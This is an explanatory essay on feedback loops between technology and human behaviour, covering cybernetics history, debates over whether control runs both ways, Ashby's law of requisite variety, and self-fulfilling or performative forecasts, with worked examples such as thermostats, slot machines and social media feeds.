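# Feedback loops between technology and human behaviour, and whether AI differs from other systems

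## The question and the parts of a feedback loop

In a feedback loop, a system's output affects its later input. Many technologies form such loops with the people who use them. The technology changes how a person behaves, and the new behaviour changes what the technology does next. Cybernetics, a field that took shape in the 1940s, studies feedback loops in machines, animals and societies. Artificial intelligence (AI) has made loops between people and technology faster and more common, which raises the question of whether they are a feature of AI in particular, of anything a computer could run, or of all technology that adjusts to its users.

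Someone sets a living-room thermostat to 20 degrees. Its switch turns the heater on when the room falls below that temperature and off when the room is warm enough. If the person still feels cold, they turn the dial up, or put on a jumper and leave the dial alone.

A slot machine works on a much slower cycle. Suppose the machines on a casino floor record how long people sit, how much they bet and when they leave. The manufacturer's designers study those records and change the next model, perhaps so that it pays small wins more often. Players get used to the new model, and their habits show up in the following year's records. The designers make the adjustments, because the machine itself does not learn.

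Social media software ranks posts in a feed by an estimate of what the user will click. When the user clicks on one, the software revises its estimate and reorders the rest within seconds. The user changes too, but more slowly, by picking up new interests or by learning that one careless click brings a week of similar posts.

Each of these loops has the same five parts: a measurement of the person, a goal, a rule for updating, an action on the person, and the person's adaptation.

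| Part | Thermostat | Slot machine | Feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement of the person | Position of the dial | Records of time, stakes and departures | Clicks |
| Goal | The temperature the user chose | Revenue, as the maker and the casino define it | Clicks, or some other score the company chose |
| Rule for updating | Fixed: heat below the setting, none above it | Designers' judgement about what to change | A program that re-estimates after each click |
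| Action on the person | Warmth | Payouts, sounds, pace of play | Order of the posts |
| Person's adaptation | Turns the dial, changes clothes | Plays longer, or moves to another machine | Clicks differently, acquires tastes |

The goal row is important because the thermostat's user chooses the goal and can read it on the dial, while the gambler and the person scrolling pursue their own ends in a loop whose goal someone else chose. The updating row distinguishes two easily confused terms. *Optimised technology* is technology that someone or something repeatedly adjusts to score better on a measure. *Adaptive technology* changes its own behaviour during use in response to what users do. The slot machine is optimised, and the feed is both optimised and adaptive. The thermostat is adaptive only in a limited sense, since its heating responds to the dial but its rule never changes.

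### Open and closed loops, gain and delay

A loop is closed when the effects of an action alter the next action. A heater on a timer is an open loop because it comes on at six whether or not anyone is at home. In *The Human Use of Human Beings*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1950) gave a similar example, the figures that dance on a music box. Messages pass only from the mechanism to the figures, and the figures' past movements have practically no effect on their next ones.

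Ranulph Glanville's *Cybernetics* gives the usual terms for feedback in a closed loop: negative feedback reduces error, and positive feedback increases it, as in the rising howl of an amplifier. Neither term implies approval or disapproval. The thermostat's feedback is negative because it turns on the heat when the room is cold. The feed's can be positive, because a click on one cycling video brings more cycling videos, which bring more clicks. One loop can contain both kinds of feedback, depending on which variable one watches. The feed's error in predicting clicks may shrink while the user spends more and more of the evening watching cycling videos.

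Gain is how strongly one part of a loop responds to a change in another, and delay is the time between the change and the response. Together they determine whether a negative loop settles. Suppose a thermostat that can both heat and cool checks the room once an hour and corrects the temperature by *g* times the gap between the room and the setting. A gap of *x* then becomes *x* − *gx* an hour later. With *g* = 0.5, a gap of 2 degrees falls to 1, then to 0.5, and so on toward zero. With *g* = 1.5, the room goes from 2 degrees too cold to 1 degree too warm, but the swings still get smaller. Above *g* = 2, each swing is larger than the last. If the thermostat instead acts on a reading that is an hour old, the limit drops from 2 to 1, and a gain of 1.5 makes the swings grow.

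### Four claims that are easy to run together

The claim that people and technology shape each other can mean several things, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for the others.

The weakest claim is mutual influence, meaning that the state of each side affects what the other does next. All three cases easily meet this condition. So does a footpath across a lawn, which walkers wear into the grass and later walkers follow.

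Control is a stronger relation, which Heylighen and Joslyn (2001) define in *Cybernetics and Second-Order Cybernetics* as maintaining a goal by actively compensating for perturbations. That definition suggests testing for control by pushing a variable off its value and seeing whether anything pushes it back. If someone opens a window in January, the heater runs longer, so the thermostat controls the room's temperature. It is much less clear that the thermostat controls anything about the person, since it doesn't restore the dial when someone turns it. Two-way control, in the strict sense, requires each side to pass this test for something about the other. Cyberneticians often use "control" more loosely, and Glanville, in *A (Cybernetic) Musing*, holds that the heater and the switch control each other equally.

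A further claim, about direction, is that the loop moves people toward whatever the machine's measure rewards. For example, if the slot machine's designers keep every change that lengthens play, players will end up playing longer than they otherwise would. Influence alone does not establish this claim, because a loop can influence people without rewarding anything, as the footpath does. Strict control isn't necessary either, because players as a group could drift without anyone correcting any single player. A rising score is weak evidence for the claim. Average playing time can rise because the machine changed its players, or because people who already liked long sessions found the machine. Distinguishing these explanations requires a comparison with similar people outside the loop.

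The last claim is that nobody outside the loop, such as a regulator, a parent, or the user in a calmer moment, can easily correct it. Whether this is true depends on things the five parts leave out: who can see the measurements, who may change the goal, and how hard it is to leave. An inspector can test a slot machine in a laboratory, but a feed is harder to inspect because its ordering differs for every user and changes during the inspection. Difficulty of correction is also separate from strength of effect, since a loop could change people a great deal and still be easy to switch off.

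### Three answers, and what would count for each

One answer is that these loops occur with all adaptive technology. This answer gains support when the claims above hold for a loop that has no computer, or for one in which people do the updating by hand. A technology that adapts to its users without affecting them in return would count against it. The slot machine is a problem for the word "adaptive", because the machine does not adapt during play, but its designers still complete a loop by changing it in response to players.

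Another answer is that the loops are a feature of computable systems in general. A computable system is one whose behaviour a computer program could reproduce step by step. The idea goes back to the mathematician Alan Turing, who in the 1930s described a universal machine, an idealised device that can carry out any procedure written as explicit steps. Payroll software is computable in this sense. So is the thermostat's switch, even if it is only a strip of bent metal, because a program could follow the same rule of turning the heat on below 20 degrees and off otherwise. AI programs are also computable, since they run on computers, but they are a small subset of computable systems, many of which, like payroll software, nobody calls AI.

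The simplest version of this second answer fails because the class is so large that it includes systems with no feedback loop. A program could reproduce every step of the music-box dance, but the audience has no effect on the dance. A more careful version, that computation adds something to a loop that already exists, may hold. To support it, one would have to name what computation adds and show that loops without computers lack it.

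The remaining answer is that the loops, or some important feature of them, are unique to AI. Evidence for this would be a feature that appears when AI does the measuring, updating or acting, and disappears when people or simple mechanisms do the same job. The feature would be a difference in kind only if the slot-machine office could not achieve it even with unlimited staff and no delay, since greater speed and finer detail are differences in degree. The answer may also vary across the four claims. For example, mutual influence could be nearly universal while resistance to correction is found only in a few recent systems.

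### How cybernetics began and AI left it

The study of these loops is older than AI as a named field. *A Short History of Cybernetics in the United States* (Umpleby, 2008) singles out two papers from 1943. One, by Arturo Rosenblueth, Wiener and Julian Bigelow, explained purposeful behaviour using only ordinary cause and effect. The other, by Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts, gave a mathematical account of how a network of neurons could produce an idea. Wiener was working on a radar-guided anti-aircraft gun at about that time. The gun illustrates the theory because the gunner measures the error in each miss and uses it to correct the next shot.

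From 1946 to 1953 the Josiah Macy, Jr. Foundation brought some of these people together in New York for ten conferences chaired by McCulloch. The mathematician John von Neumann and the anthropologists Margaret Mead and Gregory Bateson attended. Their common subject was circular causation, in which A affects B and B affects A. According to the American Society for Cybernetics' *The Macy Conferences*, the first four meetings had three different titles, the last of which was "Circular Causal and Feedback Mechanisms in Biological and Social Systems". At the sixth, in March 1949, the physicist Heinz von Foerster said he found the title daunting and proposed Wiener's new word, "cybernetics", instead.

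Wiener and von Neumann told the first meeting that their models would be useful in economics and political science, but no economist or political scientist ever attended. The biologist Max Delbrück, a guest at the fifth meeting, later called it "vacuous in the extreme and positively inane". The sixth meeting came closest to this report's subject. The psychiatrist Lawrence Kubie raised the problem of the therapist's effect on the patient, and Wiener added that scientific measurements can disturb what they measure. According to the Society's account, which it admits is incomplete, participants never explicitly discussed the observer's role again.

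Wiener's *Cybernetics* (1948) made the subject famous, and *The Human Use of Human Beings* followed in 1950 for general readers. In the second book, Wiener derived "cybernetics" from the Greek for "steersman", which is also the root of "governor", and explained why he treated communication and control together. A person who gives an order controls the outcome only by attending to the messages that come back and show whether the other party understood and obeyed. Wiener thought the situation was essentially the same when the other party is a machine, so in his view effective control by definition includes a feedback loop.

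In the 1961 preface to *Cybernetics*, Wiener called the notion of learning machines "as old as cybernetics itself" and described a checkers program from IBM's laboratories. The program scored each possible move by a weighted sum of features, such as the number of pieces and their mobility, and played the move with the highest total. Wiener observed that choosing moves this way was rigid and involved no learning. At intervals, though, the program recalculated the weights from games won and lost, and after 10 to 20 hours of this it could beat the man who had programmed it.

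By then a separate field had formed. John McCarthy's 1955 proposal for a summer project at Dartmouth College was the first appearance of the term "artificial intelligence". In *Review of The Question of Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy (1989) wrote that he invented the term partly to escape association with cybernetics. He thought its concentration on analog feedback was misguided, and he did not want to have to accept Wiener as a guru or argue with him. Cyberneticians remember the break with some bitterness. According to Glanville, the AI group took over both the subject and its funding at the 1956 meeting, with promises of military usefulness. McCarthy's recollections fit this account poorly, since he put the Dartmouth grant at $7,500 from the Rockefeller Foundation and described the later military support as new money. But he was no more neutral than Glanville. *Conjoined Twins*, a historical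 column in Communications of the ACM, describes a more gradual break, in which AI's leaders drew firm boundaries through the 1960s that excluded approaches inherited from cybernetics. Research on neural networks, which had begun within cybernetics, lost ground to programs that manipulate symbols.

Asaro's *An historical essay on cybernetics* describes how different fields took up two early problems after the split. The design of joint systems of people and machines contributed to ergonomics and human-computer interaction, while the comparison of computers with brains gave rise to cognitive science and AI. But *On AI vs/as cybernetics* points out that Wiener's cybernetic programme of statistics, pattern recognition and control theory now dominates the field McCarthy named AI.

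"AI" is still not a stable category for testing the third answer. Communications of the ACM gives an example from route-finding. In 1968 a team programming a robot published a path-searching method called A*, which became a standard part of AI. Edsger Dijkstra had earlier devised a closely related method for the same job, with no connection to AI. A feedback loop could use either method, and its effect on people would hardly depend on which research field the method came from. A difference is more likely to be found in what the loop measures, how it updates and how it acts on people.

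## Whether control runs both ways in every feedback loop

The most general claim is that whenever two things form a feedback loop, each controls the other. If that is right, two-way control cannot set AI apart from other technology, because even a heater and its switch control each other. The argument starts from a definition of feedback that requires only mutual influence, so it must also show that mutual influence implies control.

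### Ashby's test

In *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, the psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby (1956) defined feedback as a relation between two parts of a system in which each affects the other. If P affects R while R has no effect on P, then P *dominates* R. He illustrated the difference with two pairs of equations, in which x′ and y′ are the next values of x and y:

- Feedback: x′ = 2xy and y′ = x − y²
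- Dominance: x′ = 2x and y′ = x − y²

In the feedback pair, each variable's next value depends on the other's current value, while in the dominance pair, x doubles at every step regardless of y.

To test whether one part of a system affects another, Ashby would hold everything else fixed, change the first part, and compare what the second does next. People do the same when they try the switches in an unfamiliar room to see which one works the light, and they can do it without knowing the wiring. Ashby added that an effect can exist in only some states of a system, and that it can be indirect, as when x changes u and u later changes y.

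A hammer is a fixed tool, since its design stays the same however anyone uses it. Its weight affects how a carpenter swings, but no swing changes its weight, so in Ashby's terms the weight dominates the carpenter. The hammer's position, however, both depends on the carpenter's swing and affects the next one, as when a blow lands to the left of the nail. A tool that never adapts can therefore form a feedback loop with its user through a variable that the user can change.

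A phone keyboard that learns which words to suggest is an adaptive tool. After the writer has typed "Glasgow" a few times, the keyboard offers it sooner, and a different suggestion may lead the writer to tap a different word. The writer's typing has a lasting effect on how the keyboard behaves, as if the hammer's weight changed with each nail. If the writer never looks at the suggestions, they don't affect what the writer types, which is the kind of exception Ashby had in mind.

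His definition is very broad. Engineers objected that it would force them to find feedback in an ordinary pendulum, because its position and momentum affect each other. They preferred to keep the word for deliberately built return paths. Mathematicians answered that a theory which depended on finding an actual wire or nerve would be chaotic. Ashby sided with the broad definition but thought the exact wording unimportant. Under that definition, every feedback loop involves mutual influence, but whether it also involves mutual control needs a separate argument.

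### The thermostat and the pigeon

Glanville made that argument with a thermostat. In the usual description, a switch on the wall controls a boiler by turning it on and off. Glanville pointed out that the boiler also turns the switch on and off, by warming the room. So the boiler controls the switch as well, and "controller" is only a role that someone describing the system gives to one part.

His earlier version was more cautious. In *Inside every white box there are two black boxes trying to get out* (1982), he claimed that the heating system "at least partially controls the thermostat", since the boiler only partly determines the room's temperature. By *The purpose of second-order cybernetics* (2004), he had dropped the qualification, writing that control lies between the two parts and belongs to neither. He blamed the one-way description on a habit of thinking in terms of energy. The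 signal that returns to the switch carries very little energy compared with the boiler's output, so it is easy to ignore, but it matters just as much in terms of information.

The psychologist B. F. Skinner saw control running both ways in his animal experiments, which used an apparatus that gave a pigeon food when it pecked in the required way. The scientist's apparatus conspicuously controls the pigeon, he wrote in *Beyond Freedom and Dignity* (1971), but "we must not overlook the control exerted by the pigeon". The pigeon's behaviour determines when the apparatus delivers food and affects what the experimenter tries next.

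Skinner's narrower term for resistance was *countercontrol*. As Delprato (2002) explains in *Countercontrol in behavior analysis*, it covers cases in which one person imposes unpleasant conditions and another escapes or avoids them in a way that doesn't reward the first person, and may even punish them. An example is a customer who blocks a company's number after its tenth call. Countercontrol shows that the weaker side of a relationship can change what the stronger side gets. But the customer doesn't have to be holding anything about the company near a chosen value, and may only want the calls to stop.

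### Powers's objection

The main objection to Glanville's argument is that influence is not control. It comes from perceptual control theory, which William Powers and two colleagues first set out in 1960. According to this theory, living things act to keep what they perceive near certain goal values. *Social Control*, by Bourbon, Cziko and colleagues (1992), is an edited email discussion among supporters of the theory. In it, Powers defined control much as Heylighen and Joslyn do, and specified that the controller also determines the value at which the variable stays.

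Powers, Abbott and colleagues (2011), in *Perceptual Control Theory*, derive a formula for how well a system does this. In slightly simplified notation it is

p = (G*r* + *d*) / (1 + G)

where *r* is the goal, *d* is the value the variable would have with no feedback, *p* is the value it actually has, and G is the loop gain, meaning how strongly a change returns to oppose itself after one trip around the loop. Consider a heater whose output rises with the gap between the room and a goal of 20 degrees, with G = 9. If the unheated room would be at 10 degrees, the heater brings it to 19. If the weather then turns and the unheated room would be at 0, the heater still keeps it at 18. A ten-degree disturbance has moved the room by one degree. With G = 0, it would have moved the room by all ten.

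The room, on Powers's view, influences the switch without controlling it, because the room has no goal and does nothing to defend one.

A defender of Glanville could answer that the room also counteracts changes to the switch. If someone turns the switch on by hand, the extra heat soon turns it off again. But the loop does not keep the switch near any particular setting. The switch is on for most of a cold week and off for most of a mild one, while the temperature stays near 20 in both. Ashby used the same difference to choose between two water baths, where the better bath is the one whose temperature record gives no clue to the heat and cold that reached it. Likewise, one could work out the week's weather fairly well from a record of the switch, but hardly at all from a record of the room's temperature. The loop controls the temperature, and the switch is part of how it does so.

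Powers criticised Skinner along the same lines in *Skinner's Mistake* (1990). He argued that Skinner's animals were using the apparatus to get food, whereas Skinner believed the apparatus was controlling them. The best evidence for Powers's reading comes from experiments by Collier and colleagues, which Powers and colleagues describe, with rats that got all their food by pressing a lever. The rats went on eating 20 to 25 grams a day as the number of presses needed per gram rose from 20 to 1,000. Their daily presses must have risen from about 400 or 500 to at least 20,000. The rats changed their behaviour as much as they needed to keep their food intake steady, while the apparatus followed a fixed rule and kept nothing about the rats steady. Powers acknowledged, however, that when an animal is getting so little food that it could barely survive, making food easier to get leads it to press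 more, as Skinner expected.

The experimenter, unlike the apparatus, has goals. Rick Marken, a psychologist in the email discussion, called reciprocal control "a crazy notion" but allowed two exceptions: when the two sides cooperate, and when they control different things. For example, an experimenter may adjust how much pecking is required for food to keep a pigeon pecking at a certain rate, while the pigeon pecks enough to get the food it needs. Both can succeed, at least until the experimenter demands a rate the pigeon cannot manage.

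These are large exceptions. People and the organisations that design their technology usually care about different variables, so strict two-way control between them is possible. Users who deliberately train their feeds may control which subjects appear, while the company controls something else, such as the number of advertisements. A feedback loop alone does not show that control runs both ways, so each case needs its own evidence.

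### Are goals only in the eye of the observer?

Powers's objection assumes that some things have goals and others do not. Glanville would reject this distinction. His view of goals comes from second-order cybernetics, which took shape between about 1968 and 1975, when Mead and von Foerster proposed that cyberneticians apply their ideas to themselves. Von Foerster distinguished the cybernetics of observed systems from the cybernetics of observing systems, in which the person who describes a system is part of it and affected by it.

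Glanville concluded that an outside observer supplies a system's goal. The observer sees a heating system and a temperature that returns to 20 degrees, and connects the two by saying that 20 degrees is the system's goal. An observer inside the loop cannot separate the system from its goal, and so cannot know whether the system has one. If Glanville is right, there is no more reason to call the thermostat the controller than to call the room the controller.

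He is right that "goal" is a generous word for a property of bent metal, but Powers's objection does not depend on the word. The comparison between the cold week and the mild week uses only records of temperatures and switch positions, and these show that the room's temperature stayed steady while the switch's behaviour changed.

Claims about goals can also turn out false, which would be odd if observers simply made them up. Powers and colleagues test these claims by disturbing whatever they think an animal controls. Their example is the guess that beavers build dams partly to quiet running water. When researchers played the sound of rushing water through a loudspeaker, the beavers piled mud on the source of the noise. If the beavers had ignored the sound, the guess would have failed.

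The reply also weakens Glanville's own claim that control runs both ways in every loop. If nobody inside a loop can tell whether either side has a goal, then saying that the boiler controls the switch can mean only that it affects the switch. The claim then restates Ashby's definition of feedback, so it is true but no longer helps us decide whether a gambler controls anything about a casino.

Glanville's point is stronger when an observer has to infer the goal from behaviour alone than when people have stated it. Engineers can look up the score their ranking software maximises, and a user can tell a friend that she meant to stop scrolling at ten.

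### Two controllers in one room

Control most clearly runs both ways when two controllers act on the same variable with different goals. Suppose two machines share a perfectly insulated room, and each can heat or cool. One has a goal of r₁ = 20 degrees and a gain of k₁ = 3, so it supplies 3 units of heating for each degree the room is too cold, or 3 units of cooling for each degree it is too warm. The other has a goal of r₂ = 24 and a gain of k₂ = 1. The temperature T stops changing when their efforts cancel:

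k₁(r₁ − T) + k₂(r₂ − T) = 0

Solving for T gives the resting temperature:

T* = (k₁r₁ + k₂r₂) / (k₁ + k₂) = (60 + 24) / 4 = 21

At 21 degrees, one machine cools with 3 units of effort while the other heats with 3. Neither reaches its target temperature, but the machine with the higher gain gets closer.

Together the two machines resist outside disturbances better than either would alone. Sunlight that adds 4 units of heat warms the room by 1 degree when both are running, by 1⅓ degrees with only the stronger one, and by 4 degrees with only the weaker one. The pair responds exactly as a single machine with a gain of 4 and a goal of 21 would, so an observer who tested the room by warming and cooling it would infer a goal that neither machine has. This case supports Glanville better than his own example of the thermostat does. But the observer can discover the mistake by switching off one machine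 and watching the room move to 20 or 24.

The outcome changes if the machines keep adding effort until they meet their goals. Suppose the room and the outdoors are both at 21 degrees, and both machines start from rest. Every hour, each machine increases its effort by its gain times the gap between the room temperature and its goal. The machine with the goal of 20 has a gap of 1 degree and a gain of 3, so it adds 3 units of cooling. The machine with the goal of 24 has a gap of 3 degrees and a gain of 1, so it adds 3 units of heating. The room stays at 21 while both efforts grow, so thermometer readings don't show the increase. If the heating machine can supply at most 60 units, it reaches its limit after 20 hours. The cooling machine then keeps adding effort until the room settles at 20. The gains determine the temperature while both efforts are growing, but the final temperature depends on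 which machine has the higher maximum output.

People who push a swinging door from opposite sides work against each other. *Powers on Conflict in Control Systems* (2013) uses the door to explain the argument in Powers's 1973 book that better controllers have worse conflicts, because each corrects the other's effects more forcefully. Pilots can face a similar conflict when an aircraft's automatic system works against their corrections. Marken pointed out that even the winner must keep up the effort for as long as the loser keeps trying.

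The conflict also ends if one side's goal changes. If someone sets the second machine to 20, both machines' efforts can fall to almost nothing. Marken thought this the best solution, but warned that a party that always gives way can become a doormat. Something similar could happen between a person and a video app. A viewer who meant to watch for 20 minutes may resist the app's prompts at first, but a few months later may intend to watch for an hour. The viewer no longer resists, so the loop looks more harmonious. An observer would need to know what the viewer originally wanted to see what had happened.

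The comparison with an app is imperfect because software that maximises viewing time has no target like 24 degrees at which it would stop. It pushes viewing time as high as its designers and the viewer's patience allow.

### Variety and which side has more control

The two machines differed in strength, but a controller also needs enough different responses. Ashby called the number of distinct states something can take its *variety*. In his example, a press photographer has twenty subjects that each need a different exposure and focus. The camera must have at least twenty settings to produce equally good negatives of them all.

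His *law of requisite variety* makes this general. A disturbance D takes one of several values, a regulator R responds, and the two together determine an outcome. Assume that under any one response, different disturbances lead to different outcomes. If D has eight values and R has only one response, there will be eight outcomes. With two responses, R can reduce them to four at best, and with eight responses perhaps to one. On a logarithmic scale, where V stands for variety,

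V(outcome) ≥ V(disturbance) − V(regulator)

In bits, the case with two responses is 3 − 1 = 2, which corresponds to four outcomes.

The law follows from arithmetic, so no invention can get around it, but it sets only the minimum variety of responses a regulator needs. A regulator with plenty of responses can still choose the wrong ones, and it cannot choose well without information about the disturbance. The surroundings can also absorb some of the variety in disturbances, as thick walls do for a heating system.

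Ashby wrote that if R (the regulator) never varies, D (the disturbance) is in effect "exerting full control over the outcomes". He was using "control" loosely, since D could be the weather, so the law may not measure which side of a loop has more control, as it seems to. But the remark does explain one advantage of a fixed tool. A carpenter has a goal, and the hammer never changes its response in a way that works against that goal. An adaptive tool can also vary its responses, which may help or hinder its user.

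The law limits how well each side can control a particular outcome, but it does not show which side has more control overall. Ranking software can arrange posts in millions of orders, while the user can do little except scroll, click or leave. That variety gives the software a large advantage in controlling which post the user sees next. But the user can control whether they are still online at midnight by putting the phone in a drawer, whatever order the software chose.

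Glanville instead concluded that if a controller needs at least as much variety as what it controls, and each side controls the other, then both sides must have equal variety. But this assumes that each side controls the other, which is the premise in dispute. A thermostat's metal strip does not need as much variety as the house and its weather just because each affects the other.

Ashby argued that, by the law of requisite variety, Hitler's power to regulate Germany was only that of one man, although people commonly described his control as total. He added that the future would have to test this claim. It is hard to accept as a measure of a dictator's power, because dictators have subordinates, and Ashby's own account of control shows why they matter. In it, a controller chooses a target and a regulator works out how to reach it. If the regulator does this perfectly, the controller has complete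 control over the outcome without ever having to deal with disturbances. The person who turns a thermostat's dial is a controller in this sense, as is the company that runs a feed. More variety in the regulator therefore gives more control to whoever sets its target, who may not be the person using it.

### Loops with more than two parts

Ashby thought the concept of feedback became "artificial and of little use" in systems with many interconnected parts. When two parts affect each other, the properties of the loop reveal a good deal about the whole. But when four parts all affect one another, they form twenty circuits, and even knowing the properties of every circuit would not give complete information about the system. Ashby thought one had to study such a system as a whole.

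A social media feed has at least four parts: the user, the ranking software, the people who post, and the advertisers. An experiment showing that the user and the software influence each other has found one feedback loop among many. If the user starts spending more time online in the evening, the cause may be a different loop, in which people who post notice which videos the software promotes and make more like them. A study of only the user and the software would miss that loop.

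## What computation adds to the loop

A carpenter and a hammer can form a feedback loop without a computer, but computation may add something to such loops, most plausibly prediction. Programs forecast what people will do, and people who learn of a forecast may behave differently because of it.

### Computing without a loop, and a loop without computing

A program that adds up last year's rainfall from a stored file reads all its data at the start, prints a total and stops. The total cannot change the file, so there is no loop. By contrast, the governor on a steam engine, like the thermostat's metal strip, closes a loop without following written instructions. Its two weighted arms spin with the engine and swing outward as it speeds up, which narrows the steam valve and slows the engine.

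In 1997 the computer scientist Peter Wegner distinguished algorithms from interactive computation. An algorithm, as he used the word, receives its entire input before it starts. An interactive system, such as the software that sells airline seats, keeps receiving input while it runs, and its earlier output can affect later input. Wegner claimed that interactive systems can do more than Turing's universal machine. His critics replied that the machine could compute the same responses if it received the same inputs in the same order.

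A recording of the inputs leaves out the feedback loop, even if the critics are right about computing power. Suppose engineers run a feed's ranking program on last month's recorded clicks. If they change the program, the order of the posts changes but the clicks stay the same, because nobody is there to react. The same code forms a feedback loop only when it runs live, since the loop requires a connection to the user that computability alone does not provide.

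### Forecasts that come true after publication

An election forecast can change how people vote, whereas a weather forecast has no effect on the weather. In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that this kind of effect made economic forecasting impossible, since any forecast published with authority would change the activity it described. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) recounts two formal replies from 1954. Herbert Simon wrote about elections, and Grunberg and Modigliani (1954) studied prices in *The Predictability of Social Events*. Grunberg and Modigliani distinguished private forecasts, which have no effect because nobody else hears them, from public ones, and asked when a public forecast could change events and still come true.

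Suppose a candidate would win 56 percent of the vote if nobody published a forecast. When a forecast puts her above 50 percent, some of her supporters decide she is safe and stay at home, which costs her half a point for every point above 50. If P is the published forecast and R(P) is the result, then

R(P) = 56 − 0.5(P − 50)

Suppose a pollster privately estimates that a candidate will get 56 percent of the vote. If the pollster publishes 56, the candidate will get 53. If the pollster publishes 53 instead, the candidate will get 54.5. If the pollster publishes 54, the candidate will get 54, so the forecast will be correct even though publishing it lowered the candidate's share by two points.

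The number 54 is a fixed point of R, a value that the reaction returns unchanged. A graph of the result against the forecast, with both running from 0 to 100, shows why there must be one. At a forecast of 0, the result cannot be below the forecast, so the curve starts on or above the diagonal where the two are equal. At a forecast of 100, the result cannot be above the forecast, so the curve ends on or below the diagonal. A curve without jumps must therefore meet the diagonal somewhere, which is a fixed point. With several parties, the forecast consists of several numbers, and the argument needs a theorem by the mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer, who proved that a continuous rule sending every point of a solid disc or ball to a point of the same disc or ball leaves at least one point where it was.

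There can be more than one fixed point. Voters who like to back a winner might give a candidate 30 percent of the vote after any forecast of 40 percent or less, and 70 percent after any forecast of 60 percent or more, with a straight-line rise in between. A forecast of 30, 50 or 70 percent would each come true if published. A pollster who knew this could choose the winner and still forecast the result correctly, so an accurate forecast is not evidence that the forecaster had no influence on the outcome.

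Finding a fixed point is harder than proving that one exists. Palacio-Vera (2023) points out in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* that Grunberg and Modigliani's forecaster has to know the public's whole reaction to a forecast, including how far people will believe it. In the first election example, if only half of the wavering supporters believe the pollster, a forecast of 54 produces a result of 55, and the forecast that comes true is 54.8. Palacio-Vera also describes a 1964 extension of the theory to farm prices, which tend to swing because farmers decide what to grow before they know what it will sell for. The swings died away under suitable conditions when public forecasts were perfect, but with imperfect forecasts the price never reached equilibrium.

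Palacio-Vera's own model has looser conditions for correct public forecasts about some groups of people. In it, "hermits" do the opposite of what they expect most others to do, like drivers avoiding a busy road, while "trackers" do the same as others, like depositors in a bank run. Everyone revises their expectations after a mistake. If a group has a significant share of hermits, a correct public forecast is possible whenever a correct private one is, even if the forecaster doesn't know how far people will believe it. If a group has only trackers, a public forecast that everyone believes can come true even when no correct private forecast was possible, so the forecaster's main problem is credibility.

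Simon's proof treats the vote as a continuous quantity, but votes come in whole numbers. Suppose that in a club of ten, six members vote yes if the forecast is five or fewer, and five vote yes if it is six or more. No whole-number forecast comes true. A miss of one vote would hardly matter in a national election, but the miss can be larger when many people react at the same threshold. If a candidate gets 60 percent after any forecast up to 55, and 40 percent after any higher forecast, every forecast will be wrong by at least five points.

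The theorem may not establish what is possible in society. It shows only that a correct forecast exists if voters react continuously to forecasts, and only evidence about voters can show whether they do. The many election forecasts that came true don't settle this either, because some may not have affected anyone.

*On the predictability of economic events* (Jordan, 1980) continued Grunberg and Modigliani's work with a model of people trading under uncertainty. In this model, a statistically correct public prediction might not exist, even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, unless the prediction used only a very narrow class of data.

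### An agent that does the opposite

Some people would change their plans just to prove a forecast wrong. Scriven's *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior* (1965) calls such a person "contrapredictive" and argues that, under certain conditions, nobody could predict their choice even if the prediction were kept secret.

Suppose a walker can go home through the park, along the river or down the high street, and a predictor tries to infer the route from information about the walker. The walker cares more about defeating the prediction than about which route to take, knows what information the predictor has, and has time to work out what it implies. If it implies the river, the walker goes through the park. The information therefore implies either a false prediction or no prediction at all. The predictor could revise its prediction to allow for the walker's contrariness, but however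 many times it does this, the walker can reproduce the reasoning and respond to the final prediction.

The walker could also choose a route at random, which would leave the predictor with a one-in-three chance of guessing correctly. Scriven thought it was better to work out the prediction and avoid it, since that would reduce the chance to zero. With three routes, this works against two predictors who name different routes, but if three predictors each name a different route, one of them must be right.

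Scriven believed that the same strategy would defeat statistical predictions, but a prediction of 50 percent would still come true. With two routes, if the predictor concludes that the walker will take the park on *r* percent of days, the walker takes it on 100 − *r* percent. This reaction is continuous, so by Simon's argument it must have a fixed point, which here is 50 percent. To avoid this, the walker would have to make an exception, perhaps by always taking the park when the prediction is exactly 50 percent, which would make the reaction discontinuous.

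In *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*, the philosopher David Lewis and Jane Richardson find a gap elsewhere in the argument. They observe that the predictor's failure means little if the predictor merely ran out of time, so Scriven needs both sides to be able to finish their calculations. But the predictor and the walker each have to work out what the other will calculate, so the time each needs depends on the time the other has.

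The predictor and the walker may not both have enough time to finish. Suppose each needs one hour more than the other has. If the predictor has ten hours and the walker has five, only the predictor finishes, and the prediction comes true. If the walker has ten hours and the predictor has five, the predictor can only guess. No pair of times lets both finish, because each would have to be longer than the other. Scriven had not noticed that his argument assumed some pair of times would let both finish. Lewis and Richardson called this assumption the Compatibility Premise. They had no independent proof that it was false, but they saw no reason to accept it.

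Without the premise, Scriven's argument shows only that for every predictor, there is some possible walker whom that predictor cannot predict. He wanted to show that there is some possible walker whom no predictor can predict. Giving the walker unlimited time would not establish this stronger claim, because the predictor could have unlimited time too. Neither would then ever stop calculating, unless the premise were true after all.

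The philosopher Victor Gijsbers has linked Scriven's paradox to Turing's halting problem, the problem of determining whether a program will eventually stop or run forever. If a testing program could always answer this correctly for any program, someone could write a program that runs the tester on its own code and then does the opposite of what the tester outputs. It would run forever if the output was "stops", and stop if the output was "runs forever". The tester would be wrong in both cases, so no such tester can exist.

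Calculation time matters differently in Turing's argument. The contrary program contains a copy of the tester and waits for its answer, so it cannot run out of time first. The tester can avoid being wrong about this program only by never answering. Still, the conclusion has the weaker form that Lewis and Richardson accepted. Each tester fails on some program, but a different tester may be right about that program.

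Computability theory also bears on whether people can learn to make forecasts that come true. In 1989 the economist Stephen Spear applied it to people who learn what prices to expect using only computable rules. The logician Henry Gordon Rice had proved that no program can correctly tell for every program whether its output has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. So no program can reliably tell for every forecasting rule whether its forecasts come true when people act on them. Particular rules can still be easy to check. In the first election example, a pollster who knows how voters react can confirm with one line of arithmetic that 54 works.

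Computability therefore limits what a forecaster can do about people's reactions, but this limit is not specific to AI. Turing modelled his machine on a person calculating with pencil and paper, so an office of clerks would face the same limit.

### Models that retrain on their own effects

Forecasters usually don't know how people will react to a forecast, so they often update it after seeing what happens. The current theory of this process comes from *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021), which calls a prediction performative when it affects the outcome it predicts. For example, a bank that expects a borrower to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

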